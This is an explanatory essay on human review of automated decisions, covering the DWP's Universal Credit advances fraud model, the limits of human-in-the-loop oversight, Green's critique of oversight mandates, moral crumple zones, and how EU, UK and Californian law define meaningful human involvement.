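# Human authorisation of automated decisions and limits on what algorithms may do

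## Automated decisions and where a person can stand in them

Automated decision-making is the use of computer programs to make decisions that people used to make, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a benefit, interview a job applicant or fund a medical treatment. Some programs make the decision alone, while others produce a score or recommendation and an employee decides. Many laws and products require a person to approve certain outcomes before they take effect, and this approval is called authorisation.

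The requirement assumes that the person will catch problems and act on them. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that oversight staff should detect malfunctions and violations of fundamental rights, including discrimination, and intervene. Whether they can do so depends a good deal on where they stand in the process and what they can see from there. A single benefit claim can show most of the possible positions.

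### One claim, from data to payment

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people with low incomes or no work. New claimants who can't cover their bills until the first payment can ask for an advance and repay it monthly. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit, used to check every claimant's circumstances in person before paying an advance. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) recounts that after applications moved online, the National Audit Office reported 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in about eighteen months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The department responded in part with a program that scores each advance request for fraud before the money is paid.

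DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, describes how a request is handled. The Universal Credit system passes the details of the claim to the model in real time, and the model returns the probability that the request is fraudulent. According to the legal magazine Counsel, the system flags the request for a DWP employee when that probability exceeds a threshold. The flag is the closest thing in this process to a recommendation, though only a recommendation to look more closely. The employee then reviews the available information and makes the decision, which settles the case by approving or declining the request. The action comes afterwards, when the department pays the money or keeps it. An action is any step that changes something outside the program, such as sending a payment, deleting a file or placing an order.

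A refused applicant can ask again or appeal in the ordinary way. The refusal does not affect the underlying claim to Universal Credit, because entitlement is a separate decision.

DWP calls the employee "the ultimate safeguard" and writes that the model does no automated decision-making. For refusals that looks right. But the same record mentions requests that are "approved automatically", and no person reads those before payment. So the department has put a person in front of every refusal and in front of only some of the grants. (Whether an arrangement like this counts as human involvement in law is a separate matter, with its own tests.)

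People could also check the process at other points. A supervisor could watch requests go through and halt payments if something looked wrong. An auditor could examine the model itself or a batch of old decisions. An appeal officer sees a case only if the applicant challenges a refusal. Nobody appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received, so appeals can expose wrongful refusals but not wrongful payments.

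### Written rules and learned rules

A programmer can write the rule behind a score by hand. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, counts systems that run on predefined rules as automated decision-making, as well as those that use artificial intelligence, in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One of its examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. The system compared the income a welfare recipient had reported with the tax office's figure, and a mismatch often led to a debt notice. Anyone with access to a rule like that can read and challenge it. Being readable didn't make Robodebt's rule fair, and the scheme caused widespread injustice.

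The other way is to let a training program find the rule in old cases. DWP's accounts for 2021–22, as The Independent reported, describe an algorithm that builds a model from historic fraud and error data "without being explicitly programmed by a human being". In outline, engineers collect past requests, each with its characteristics $x$ and a label $y$ that is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise. They choose a general formula $f_\theta(x)$ with many adjustable numbers $\theta$. The training program changes those numbers until the formula's outputs match the old labels as closely as it can. The score for a new request is $p = f_\theta(x)$, and nobody wrote down which combinations of characteristics should raise it.

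People still make many choices in a learned system. They pick the old cases, decide what counts as fraud, and set the threshold $t$ for sending a request to an employee. That threshold adds a handwritten rule (refer if $p \geq t$) on top of the learned one. People also produce the labels on the old cases. The Guardian's diagram *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows the outcome of each review going back into the algorithm. An employee who wrongly refuses someone therefore harms that person and also supplies a bad example for later versions of the model.

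In practice, programmers check written and learned rules differently. They can read a written rule before anyone runs it. They can also read some learned rules, such as small decision trees, but with most large models they find out what the rule does by trying it on cases, and those cases may not include the one that matters.

### In, on and over the loop

The usual terms for a person's position come from control engineering, where a sensor feeds a controller, the controller drives a motor, and the sensor measures the result. When an operator is part of that circuit, there is a human in the loop. With automated decisions, the phrase means that each decision waits for a person's authorisation, but many writers use it more loosely. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* also includes people who only give guidance or correct errors.

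A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. "Human over the loop" is a less settled term. Serco's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Systems*, a company glossary entry, defines it as strategic oversight, in which a person sets the framework the system works within. In practice, the person chooses the goals and thresholds, then reviews the totals. *Automated decision-making* (2022), a conceptual paper, adds the human out of the loop, which describes DWP's staff when the system approves an advance automatically.

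In-the-loop and on-the-loop roles differ in what happens if the person does nothing. A payment request stays unpaid until an in-the-loop reviewer approves it, while payments continue unless an on-the-loop supervisor stops them. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that talk of loops hides this difference. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means sending them information they don't normally have to act on, whereas a control loop by default sends an instruction that changes something. An organisation can promise a human in the loop, provide only the information, and never say which sense it meant. Their complaint seems fair, and it is a reason to check what happens by default before considering what the role is called.

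Each position also has its own blind spots.

The reviewer in the loop sees one case in full, before anything irreversible happens. DWP doesn't show the employee the risk score or reveal that the model made the referral, and it mixes in control cases picked at random. This is meant to guard against automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It may only partly work, since receiving a referral is itself a hint. The employee also can't see the cases that weren't sent for review, or any pattern across those that were.

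A person on the loop sees every decision as it happens, but in little detail. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, or roughly 3,800 a day. A supervisor might notice a sudden surge in advances but would never notice one forged tenancy. The supervisor also has to stay alert while nothing goes wrong. EDPS cites an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators faulted both the driver's distraction and Uber's design, which did too little to keep her attention on the road.

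A person over the loop sees totals, which can reveal patterns that no single case file contains. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the tool, shows that in the year to March 2025 the model referred applicants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, yet referrals in the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to prove correct. An employee who reviewed only the older applicants' requests, however carefully, could not have discovered this. The department concluded that the model was not working as effectively as expected for some age groups, and promised to retrain it.

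But totals depend on how each case is classified. DWP counts a referral as "correct" if an employee went on to refuse payment, so the wrongful refusal of an honest person also counts as correct. Totals also arrive late. EDPS makes this point about sampling, where staff check a selection of decisions afterwards. By then the harm may have happened, and people outside the sample may never learn of a mistake in their case. DWP does send a random sample of low-scoring requests to its staff, to look for fraud that the model missed.

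### Limiting conclusions and limiting actions

A rule-maker might restrict which conclusions a program may reach, or which facts it may use to reach them. A different kind of restriction limits what the program can do once it has reached a conclusion.

The advances model shows how hard the first is to pin down. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, looked into claims that the model discriminated by nationality. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA said it was satisfied, partly because of classified material that outsiders can't check, that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. It took no further action. Yet DWP's own assessment found that in 2024–25 the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Both findings can be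 true, because a model that doesn't use nationality can still respond to other details of a claim, and those may differ between the two groups. Employees refused the referred requests at about the same rate in both groups, which means that non-UK nationals also had more than twice as many mistaken referrals per request.

An action limit is a rule, fixed in advance and enforced from outside the system, that determines which actions are possible whatever the algorithm's output. Suppose a bank's program calculates a 99 per cent probability that an account is fraudulent. If the program's login only lets it add cases to an investigator's queue, it cannot close the account, even if the probability rises to 100 per cent. An engineer can check this by reading the list of permissions, without understanding the model. DWP's process limits refusals in the same way, because the model can refer a request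 but only an employee can decline it.

Pausing a payment is itself an action, though this is easy to miss. In The Guardian's 2023 diagram, a high score led to human review "while payment of benefit paused", so the claimant lost the use of the money before a person made the decision. DWP later continued to flag claims but stopped pausing them during the checks, according to the news report *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*. Michael Clarke of the charity Turn2us told Big Issue that this was a "positive step", though he still worried about the pressure on claimants to respond quickly to investigators. For advances, a referred request is still not paid until an employee approves it. The median wait was one day for referred requests that were approved, and zero days for requests that no fraud control had picked up.

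### The two errors of review

A reviewer can err by approving a bad decision or by blocking a good one. These errors are separate from the program's own, which the reviewer may reduce or add to. An override, in which the reviewer rejects or changes what the program proposed, may correct an error or introduce a new one.

Let $q$ be the share of the system's proposed decisions that are wrong, $m$ the share of those wrong ones that the reviewer misses, and $b$ the share of good ones that the reviewer blocks. If every override turns a wrong outcome into a right one or the reverse, the share of wrong outcomes after review is

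$$qm + (1-q)b.$$

Review lowers the number of errors only when $q(1-m)$, the mistakes it catches, exceeds $(1-q)b$, the mistakes it adds. If 20 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, a reviewer who catches half of them and blocks 2 per cent of the good ones removes 10 errors and creates about 20, so the total rises from 20 to about 30. The more accurate the system, the easier it is for a fairly careful reviewer to increase the number of errors. But this reviewer is still worth having if a bad decision that slips through does more than twice the damage of a good one blocked.

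Rubber-stamping, or routinely approving outputs without assessing them, sets $m$ to 1 and $b$ to 0. The formula then reduces to $q$, the system's error rate without a person involved. The EDPS similarly says that a process is in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Automation bias raises $m$ even when nobody intends it.

Who is harmed by each error depends on what the system proposes. If a referral in the advances case leans towards refusal, a reviewer who wrongly accepts it leaves an honest applicant without money for the rent, and one who wrongly overrides it pays a fraudster. DWP told MPs that over three years its staff had rejected around 7,000 requests that the model rated high-risk, which directly saved less than £5 million. That is at most a little over £700 a request, which is a small sum for the department but could be a month's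 living costs for an applicant wrongly refused.

A review burden falls on claimants even when the reviewer gets the answer right. DWP is now testing a second model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review while staff still make the decision. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab put the share of such reviews that find a payment error at 21 per cent, so the other claimants go through a review that finds none.

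It is an open question whether the reviewers who authorise automated decisions catch enough bad ones to make up for the good ones they block and the people they delay. It also matters why programs reach conclusions that surprise the people who made them, because a reviewer can hardly watch for an error that nobody foresaw. Another open question is whether a limit on a program's actions can replace the review of each case if it holds whatever the program concludes.

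## The argument for authorising every decision

Lawmakers who require a person to approve automated decisions seldom spell out why they expect the approval to help. Written out in steps, the usual reasoning goes like this:

1. Automated decisions are sometimes wrong in ways that matter.
2. A person who looks at the case can tell.
3. That person has the time, information and authority to act on it.
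4. The person will use them.
5. So authorisation prevents harm.

The first four steps are factual claims, and evidence about a particular system could show any of them to be false.

### Testing the premises

Automated decisions do sometimes go wrong. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find benefit fraud. It flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them didn't check. It then charged those who didn't answer with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without staff involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. An auditor could refute this premise for another system if a random sample of its decisions contained almost no errors, or only errors that staff could undo before anyone suffered.

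It is much less certain that a person can tell when the program is wrong. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers cases with known answers and unlimited time. If the reviewers identified the program's mistakes no better than chance, the premise would be false for that kind of case.

Michigan is probably weaker evidence than it first appears that people can spot false accusations. Fraud findings were wrong in 44 per cent of the cases a person had reviewed, compared with 93 per cent of the rest. But if the two groups of cases had been alike before review, staff would have had to reject roughly 87 of every 93 false accusations, while keeping all the true ones, to reach 44 per cent. It seems likelier that the groups already differed, and even among the reviewed cases nearly half of the findings were wrong.

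*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives a more general reason to doubt that reviewers will catch a program's mistakes. Agencies adopt a program because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to correct it. Judging someone else's prediction is harder than making your own. This worry is strongest when the reviewer sees the same data the program uses, and weaker when the reviewer has information the program lacks. When the prediction is about the future, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, the reviewer also has no record of the right answer to check it against at the time.

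An inspector could check whether the reviewer has time, information and authority without running an experiment. The inspector could look at how many minutes each case gets, what appears on the reviewer's screen, and what happened to the last few overrides. If managers quietly reversed them, the reviewer had no authority in practice, even if the job description included it.

The override rate is a poor test of whether reviewers will use their powers. It would be low if the program were very accurate, even if reviewers were willing to intervene, and it can be high because people also override programs that were right. It would be better to insert known errors among the ordinary cases and count how many the reviewers stop.

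Even if all four premises are mostly true, the conclusion may be weaker than it sounds. Let $s$ be the share of wrong proposals that a person with the file could recognise. Let $t$ be the share of those for which the reviewer has the time, information and authority, and $u$ the share of those on which the reviewer then acts. The share of errors caught is

$$1 - m = s\,t\,u,$$

where $m$ is again the share that the reviewer misses. If $s$, $t$ and $u$ are each 80 per cent, the reviewer catches only 51 per cent of the errors. The argument also has no premise about the good decisions that a reviewer wrongly blocks.

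### Reasons that don't depend on catching errors

Someone could give up the whole argument and still want a person to approve each decision.

One reason for having a human authorise every decision is respect for the person judged. People may object to a machine deciding whether they keep their home or their liberty even if it decides correctly, and Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. If respect is the aim, a signature in a back office won't achieve much, because the applicant never learns that anybody paid attention. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises writing on oversight for usually centring on the operator, and would ask instead whether the person being judged has room to understand, question and reshape the decision.

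Another reason is that a person can use discretion in unusual cases. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. Crootof and colleagues class a doctor's departure from the estimate as a form of correction. It is close to catching an error, but the program has made no mistake about patients in general, and the doctor departs from its estimate because the general rule doesn't fit this patient. They also warn that if staff tailored every case, the system would lose the fairness of treating like cases alike.

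A third reason is that somebody should answer for the outcome. An applicant can ask an official for reasons, and a court or an employer can punish the official for bad ones, but none of this works on a program.

Requiring a person to authorise each decision also slows the process down. Michigan later reversed 44,000 fraud cases. A clerk who spent half an hour on each would have needed more than ten years to get through them. Even if the clerk never caught an error, a journalist or a judge might have noticed the problem in that time.

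### One reviewer, several jobs

These reasons call for rather different jobs. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop may have:

- correcting the program's errors, its biases and its poor fit to particular situations
- taking over, or stopping everything, when the system breaks down
- giving reasons for the decision
- protecting the dignity of the people it affects
- carrying the liability or the blame
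- standing in as proof that somebody did something, or for human values generally
- slowing the process
- keeping a job that would otherwise disappear, which they call the "warm body" role
- linking the system to the people who use it

One person often fills several of these roles at once, and policymakers rarely say which they have in mind. The warm body role has political support. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes a wave of American bills with human-in-the-loop provisions, which unions regard as vital protection against job losses. The article warns that such provisions could co-opt workers instead of putting them at the centre.

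A design that helps reviewers in one role can badly hinder them in another. For example, not telling DWP's reviewers about the model's part in a referral helps them correct errors but makes it harder for them to give reasons. A reviewer can explain a refusal, but can't explain to an honest applicant why the department delayed her payment.

Making reviewers answerable for decisions also conflicts with relying on them to correct the program. If managers punish reviewers for overrides that turn out badly, but never for agreeing with the program, a sensible reviewer will agree with it. The organisation then has someone to hold responsible for every decision, but its reviewers are less likely to correct the program's mistakes.

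The delay caused by having a person authorise every decision would have protected people from MIDAS, but in a system that pays benefits it would keep claimants waiting for money to pay the rent.

Crootof and colleagues add that a regulator may knowingly accept a less accurate system for the sake of some other value. A reviewer who catches no errors may therefore still be serving the purpose the regulator had in mind, but nobody can check this unless that purpose was stated.

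### The reviewer measured on speed

For the role of preventing harm, there is a more exact account of what a reviewer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the assumption that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person is effective at it if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
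- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose any available course of action and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do what the role requires.

All four conditions are matters of degree. How much knowledge is enough depends on the setting, and Sterz and colleagues leave this vague on purpose. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why a reviewer fails than for predicting how many errors they will catch.

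Suppose an insurer employs a nurse to review a program's proposals to refuse treatment. She can overturn any of them. The insurer expects her to finish 15 cases an hour, or one every four minutes. Agreeing with the program takes her two minutes. Overriding it takes 22, because she has to read the medical notes and write a justification. If she overrides a share $r$ of the cases, her average time per case is $2 + 20r$ minutes, which stays within the target only when

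$$r \leq \frac{4-2}{22-2} = 0.1.$$

The insurer's target effectively stops her from overriding more than a tenth of the proposals, though the insurer never explicitly forbade it. If 15 per cent of the proposals are wrong, she must let at least a third of the errors through or fall behind. She may let through even more, because this estimate assumes that two minutes is long enough to spot which cases need a proper look.

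In discussing causal power, Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, from options that are real but unattractive. The nurse has a real option to overturn any single refusal, but over a whole shift she runs out of time to use it. Asking only whether she could have overturned this particular refusal would miss that problem.

Her epistemic access is poor because she can't learn in two minutes what she would have learned from the notes. Her self-control is probably adequate in the morning but doubtful by the hundredth case of the day, when exhaustion makes it harder to stay attentive.

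Her intentions are the most difficult part. She may care about patients, but her employer rewards her for finishing cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a hiring manager who has to fill vacancies with the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. They also suspect that reviewers who must report each override may avoid those they expect to struggle to explain. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four conditions, concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work could improve their intentions. Her conflict comes from the target for finishing cases, so a better screen wouldn't remove it.

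The nurse has the authority to refuse but still can't do the job. A regulator who checked only her authority would approve the arrangement.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. If the insurer deprives the nurse of the time to understand a case, it therefore weakens the grounds for blaming her when the refusal turns out to be wrong. Reviewers seem to feel something similar. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The public may still blame reviewers in that position.

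### Cover for bad systems

Green's main objection is that requiring human approval can itself do harm. He collected 41 policy documents worldwide that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Another 14 stress that a person must have discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

These approaches rest on different parts of the argument. A ban on solely automated decisions, read literally, only requires a person to be present. Requiring human discretion also gives that person authority. The documents on meaningful input also call for the reviewer to understand the program and weigh other information, though none of them defines "meaningful" precisely. Green interprets the experiments as showing that people can't reliably do any of this.

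He then argues that the requirement makes flawed systems easier to adopt. When critics say that a proposed program is inaccurate or unfair, the agency replies that a person will make the final decision. The criticism loses its force, and the agency adopts the program with the flaw still in it. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps to decide what support job seekers get. When people raised concerns, the service called it a mere "second opinion".

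The clearest case is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court relied on judges' discretion to deal with the program's errors and biases, which worried it. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because there is no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if it may change one, the court's reassurance means little. This objection is slightly overstated, since a score could change other sentences without having changed Loomis's, but the court would still need to justify using the score in those cases.

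Green shows that agencies and courts point to human discretion when they defend a program, but not that they would have abandoned the program without a reviewer to point to. *Loomis* is the closest evidence for this, because the court in that case made discretion a condition of use.

Green also argues that better reviewers wouldn't remove the objection, and might make it worse. Some people think it is unjust for the police to have facial recognition at all. A reviewer who caught every false match would make the technology more accurate and harder to oppose.

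### The moral crumple zone

The requirement also affects who takes the blame. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

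In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish defines a "moral crumple zone" as a situation in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure over which that person had limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology at the operator's expense.

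One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off backup pumps that were cooling the reactor because their instruments misled them, which turned a small accident into a large one. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, so they had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also put up with clogged filters for weeks. Within a fortnight, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to "human error" in a front-page headline.

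The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona followed a similar course. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving.

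Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and that months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard of it. Someone who reviews automated decisions with a screen full of information and a button marked "refuse" is much easier to blame than those technicians, even if nobody gave the reviewer time to read the screen.

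Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The operators she describes were also mostly running machines, whereas a reviewer like the nurse approves decisions one at a time. If anything, the nurse is more exposed to blame, because her name is on every refusal.

### Approving the system before the case

Green doesn't want to abolish reviewers and let programs run alone. He wants institutions to do the main work of oversight before a program makes any decisions. In his proposal, an agency must first publish a written case for using the program. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, he would simply ban. For the rest, the agency has to consider how much the decision depends on discretion and how far rigorous testing supports the program:

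| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is trustworthy** | Mainly or only the program decides | People decide, with the program's help only where research shows a benefit |
| **Program isn't trustworthy** | People decide, with the program's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If the agency plans to combine the program with human judgment, it must also show that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory tests with ordinary people, then with the staff who would do the job, and monitoring after launch. The default would be to assume that reviewers don't catch errors until the agency proves that they do. Under this rule, the insurer would have to show that nurses with four minutes a case can spot bad refusals, which it would struggle to do.

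Then the public, or a body answerable to it, decides whether the agency may go ahead. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. He admits that getting people to take part in such decisions is still an open problem.

The obvious objection to Green's scheme is that an institution can't see the individual case. A council can examine error rates, but it won't know that a particular patient refuses transfusions. Green partly agrees. He cites Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethics and context, and an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The objection doesn't defeat his scheme, because it keeps people in charge of decisions that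 need a lot of discretion.

The argument for authorising every decision does have force when decisions look routine, and Green might leave those mainly to a program. Unusual cases can turn up among them too, and no test before launch will find them all. The person affected could ask for a human review afterwards, but Green himself criticises that remedy because it puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know how to ask.

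Still, a reviewer who signs every case closes this gap only if she notices the unusual ones. The nurse has two minutes to spend on a refusal that looks like the hundred before it, and she probably won't notice. The reply is a good argument for letting the patient reach someone with time to listen before the refusal takes effect, but a weaker one for requiring a signature on every file.

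## What the law counts as human involvement

Suppose a delivery company uses a program that has learned from past records which drivers to dismiss. It scores each driver on attendance, speed and complaints, and proposes to dismiss those with the worst scores. A manager can reject any proposal. One afternoon he approves 200 dismissals in four hours and rejects none, spending an average of 72 seconds on each.

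Having a person authorise every dismissal doesn't guarantee that a company has obeyed the law. Some rules require a person to make a real decision before the dismissal takes effect. Others require evidence that supports the program's output, a review if the worker asks for one, or a system designed so that somebody can oversee it. Several of these rules may apply to the same dismissal.

### A real decision before the outcome takes effect

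Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect a person to a similar degree, such as ending their employment. *Iluzja kontroli* (Kaczmarczyk, 2026), a Polish study of human oversight in EU law, explains that a company may still fully automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation permits it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

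Article 22 therefore restricts what companies can do without a person in the loop, but doesn't oblige them to include one. The restriction doesn't apply to decisions that aren't "solely" automated. According to Kaczmarczyk, courts and regulators expect the reviewer to be able to understand the result and change it. They reject a literal reading of the article, under which 200 clicks would be enough to exempt the delivery company. She complains that the law still lacks detailed criteria for telling real involvement from symbolic involvement, so companies can get by with very little.

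In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether humans had been sufficiently involved in Uber's decisions to deactivate the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Deactivation ended the drivers' work for the company. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions. Uber replied that employees on a specialist team had investigated and decided, and a lower court accepted this. The appeal court disagreed, finding that Uber hadn't shown what qualifications or knowledge those employees had, and it regarded their part as little more than symbolic. Uber therefore had to give the drivers information about the automated decisions.

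So a company can employ real reviewers and still lose in court if it can't show what they contributed. Kaczmarczyk also draws on a Dutch ruling against SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, and an Italian ruling against an algorithm used by the delivery firm Deliveroo. She reads both as being about people who had no real power to intervene. But by her account the Dutch court objected to a lack of transparency and the Italian court to discrimination, so the Uber ruling is a better guide to what a reviewer has to do.

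### When the score is the decision

Uber ran the program and employed the reviewers, but some companies buy their scores from another company. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells lenders an estimate of how likely a person is to repay. After a lender turned down a woman whom the court papers call OQ, she asked SCHUFA how it had worked out her score. The agency gave her the score and a rough outline of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since lenders choose whom to lend to.

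The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and a program had plainly done the calculation. To assess the effect, they relied on the referring German court's finding that lenders almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. They concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

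The judges were worried about a gap in protection. SCHUFA could have declined to explain the score because it hadn't refused the loan, and the lender couldn't have explained it because lenders don't generally know how SCHUFA calculates scores. The judges also treated Article 22 as a general ban with exceptions, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

After this ruling, if lenders follow the score nearly every time, a careful loan officer makes little difference to SCHUFA's position, because the court looked at the earlier step of producing the score, in which no person took part. If the delivery company bought its scores from a supplier and followed them nearly every time, the supplier might be making automated decisions about drivers it had never dealt with. The reasoning is weaker for a program the company runs itself, because the company then has both the score and the means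 to explain it.

The court gave no figure for "strongly". A low override rate is a poor test of how well reviewers do their job, but it is good evidence of strong reliance because it shows how closely outcomes follow the score. Awkwardly, an agency could fall under Article 22 because its scores were accurate and a lender that checked every file thoroughly agreed with them.

### The plan to loosen Article 22

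In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The draft replaces the wording about a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a provision that companies may make them in the three situations that are now exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. But the draft still limits companies to the same three situations, so the loss of protection may be smaller than it sounds.

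A change to the contract exception looks more important. Under the Commission's draft, a company could count a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. At present, the delivery company would struggle to argue that it needed to fully automate its dismissals of drivers, because managers can make those decisions. The new wording would remove that objection.

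The Council, which represents the member states' governments, seems less keen. Its first compromise draft, from early 2026, appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft added a statement to the explanatory text that people have a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, as Agence Europe reported in *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

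The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Two summaries, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* from the Society for Computers & Law and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, cover the main GDPR changes without mentioning Article 22. This is consistent with the Council keeping the present wording but doesn't establish it.

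None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to adopt a position before it can negotiate with the Council, and Rijo counts more than 1,000 amendments there (*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until Parliament and the Council agree on a new text, the present Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

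### Tests for the person who decides

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under Article 22A of the UK version, added by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national data protection regulator, contrasts two situations. Either a person can really influence the decision before it applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it, or a person applies the program's output without properly considering whether it was right.

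The manager at the delivery company fits both descriptions. He could have rejected any of the dismissals, and he can hardly have considered most of them. The ICO's worked example suggests that the second fact matters more. In it, a recruiting manager can see each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green score. She was trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated because she didn't use the access and authority she had.

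Most employers told the regulator, the ICO, that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager reviewed the scores and picked the candidates. The ICO's evidence indicated that in practice the tools were making solely automated decisions. It often found that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. A single process can therefore give some applicants a human decision and others an automated one, and the unsuccessful applicants, who most need human review, are likely to go without it.

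The ICO also doesn't count the people who choose a scoring model's features and weights as involved in a particular decision, because they make those choices long before anyone applies. The same goes for the delivery company's engineers.

California's privacy regulations contain a more explicit test. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. Human involvement exists only if a reviewer meets three conditions, which the law firm Taft sets out in *Reminder* (2026):

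- The reviewer knows how to interpret the program's output and use it to make the decision.
- The reviewer reviews and analyses the output, along with any other relevant information.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

These conditions overlap with those Sterz and colleagues proposed for effective oversight, since they cover both knowledge and power. But they don't address what the reviewer wants or the targets the employer sets. The middle condition is the hardest for the delivery company to meet, because somebody has to analyse the other information, not just have it available. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

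In Britain and California, failing the test doesn't make a decision unlawful in itself. The ICO says an employer can either involve a person meaningfully in every decision, or automate fully and provide the safeguards in Article 22C, which include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it. British rules are tighter for sensitive data such as health records, which could matter if the delivery company's attendance scores include sick leave. A Californian business that fails the test must give notice before using the technology, explain its logic on request and usually let people opt out.

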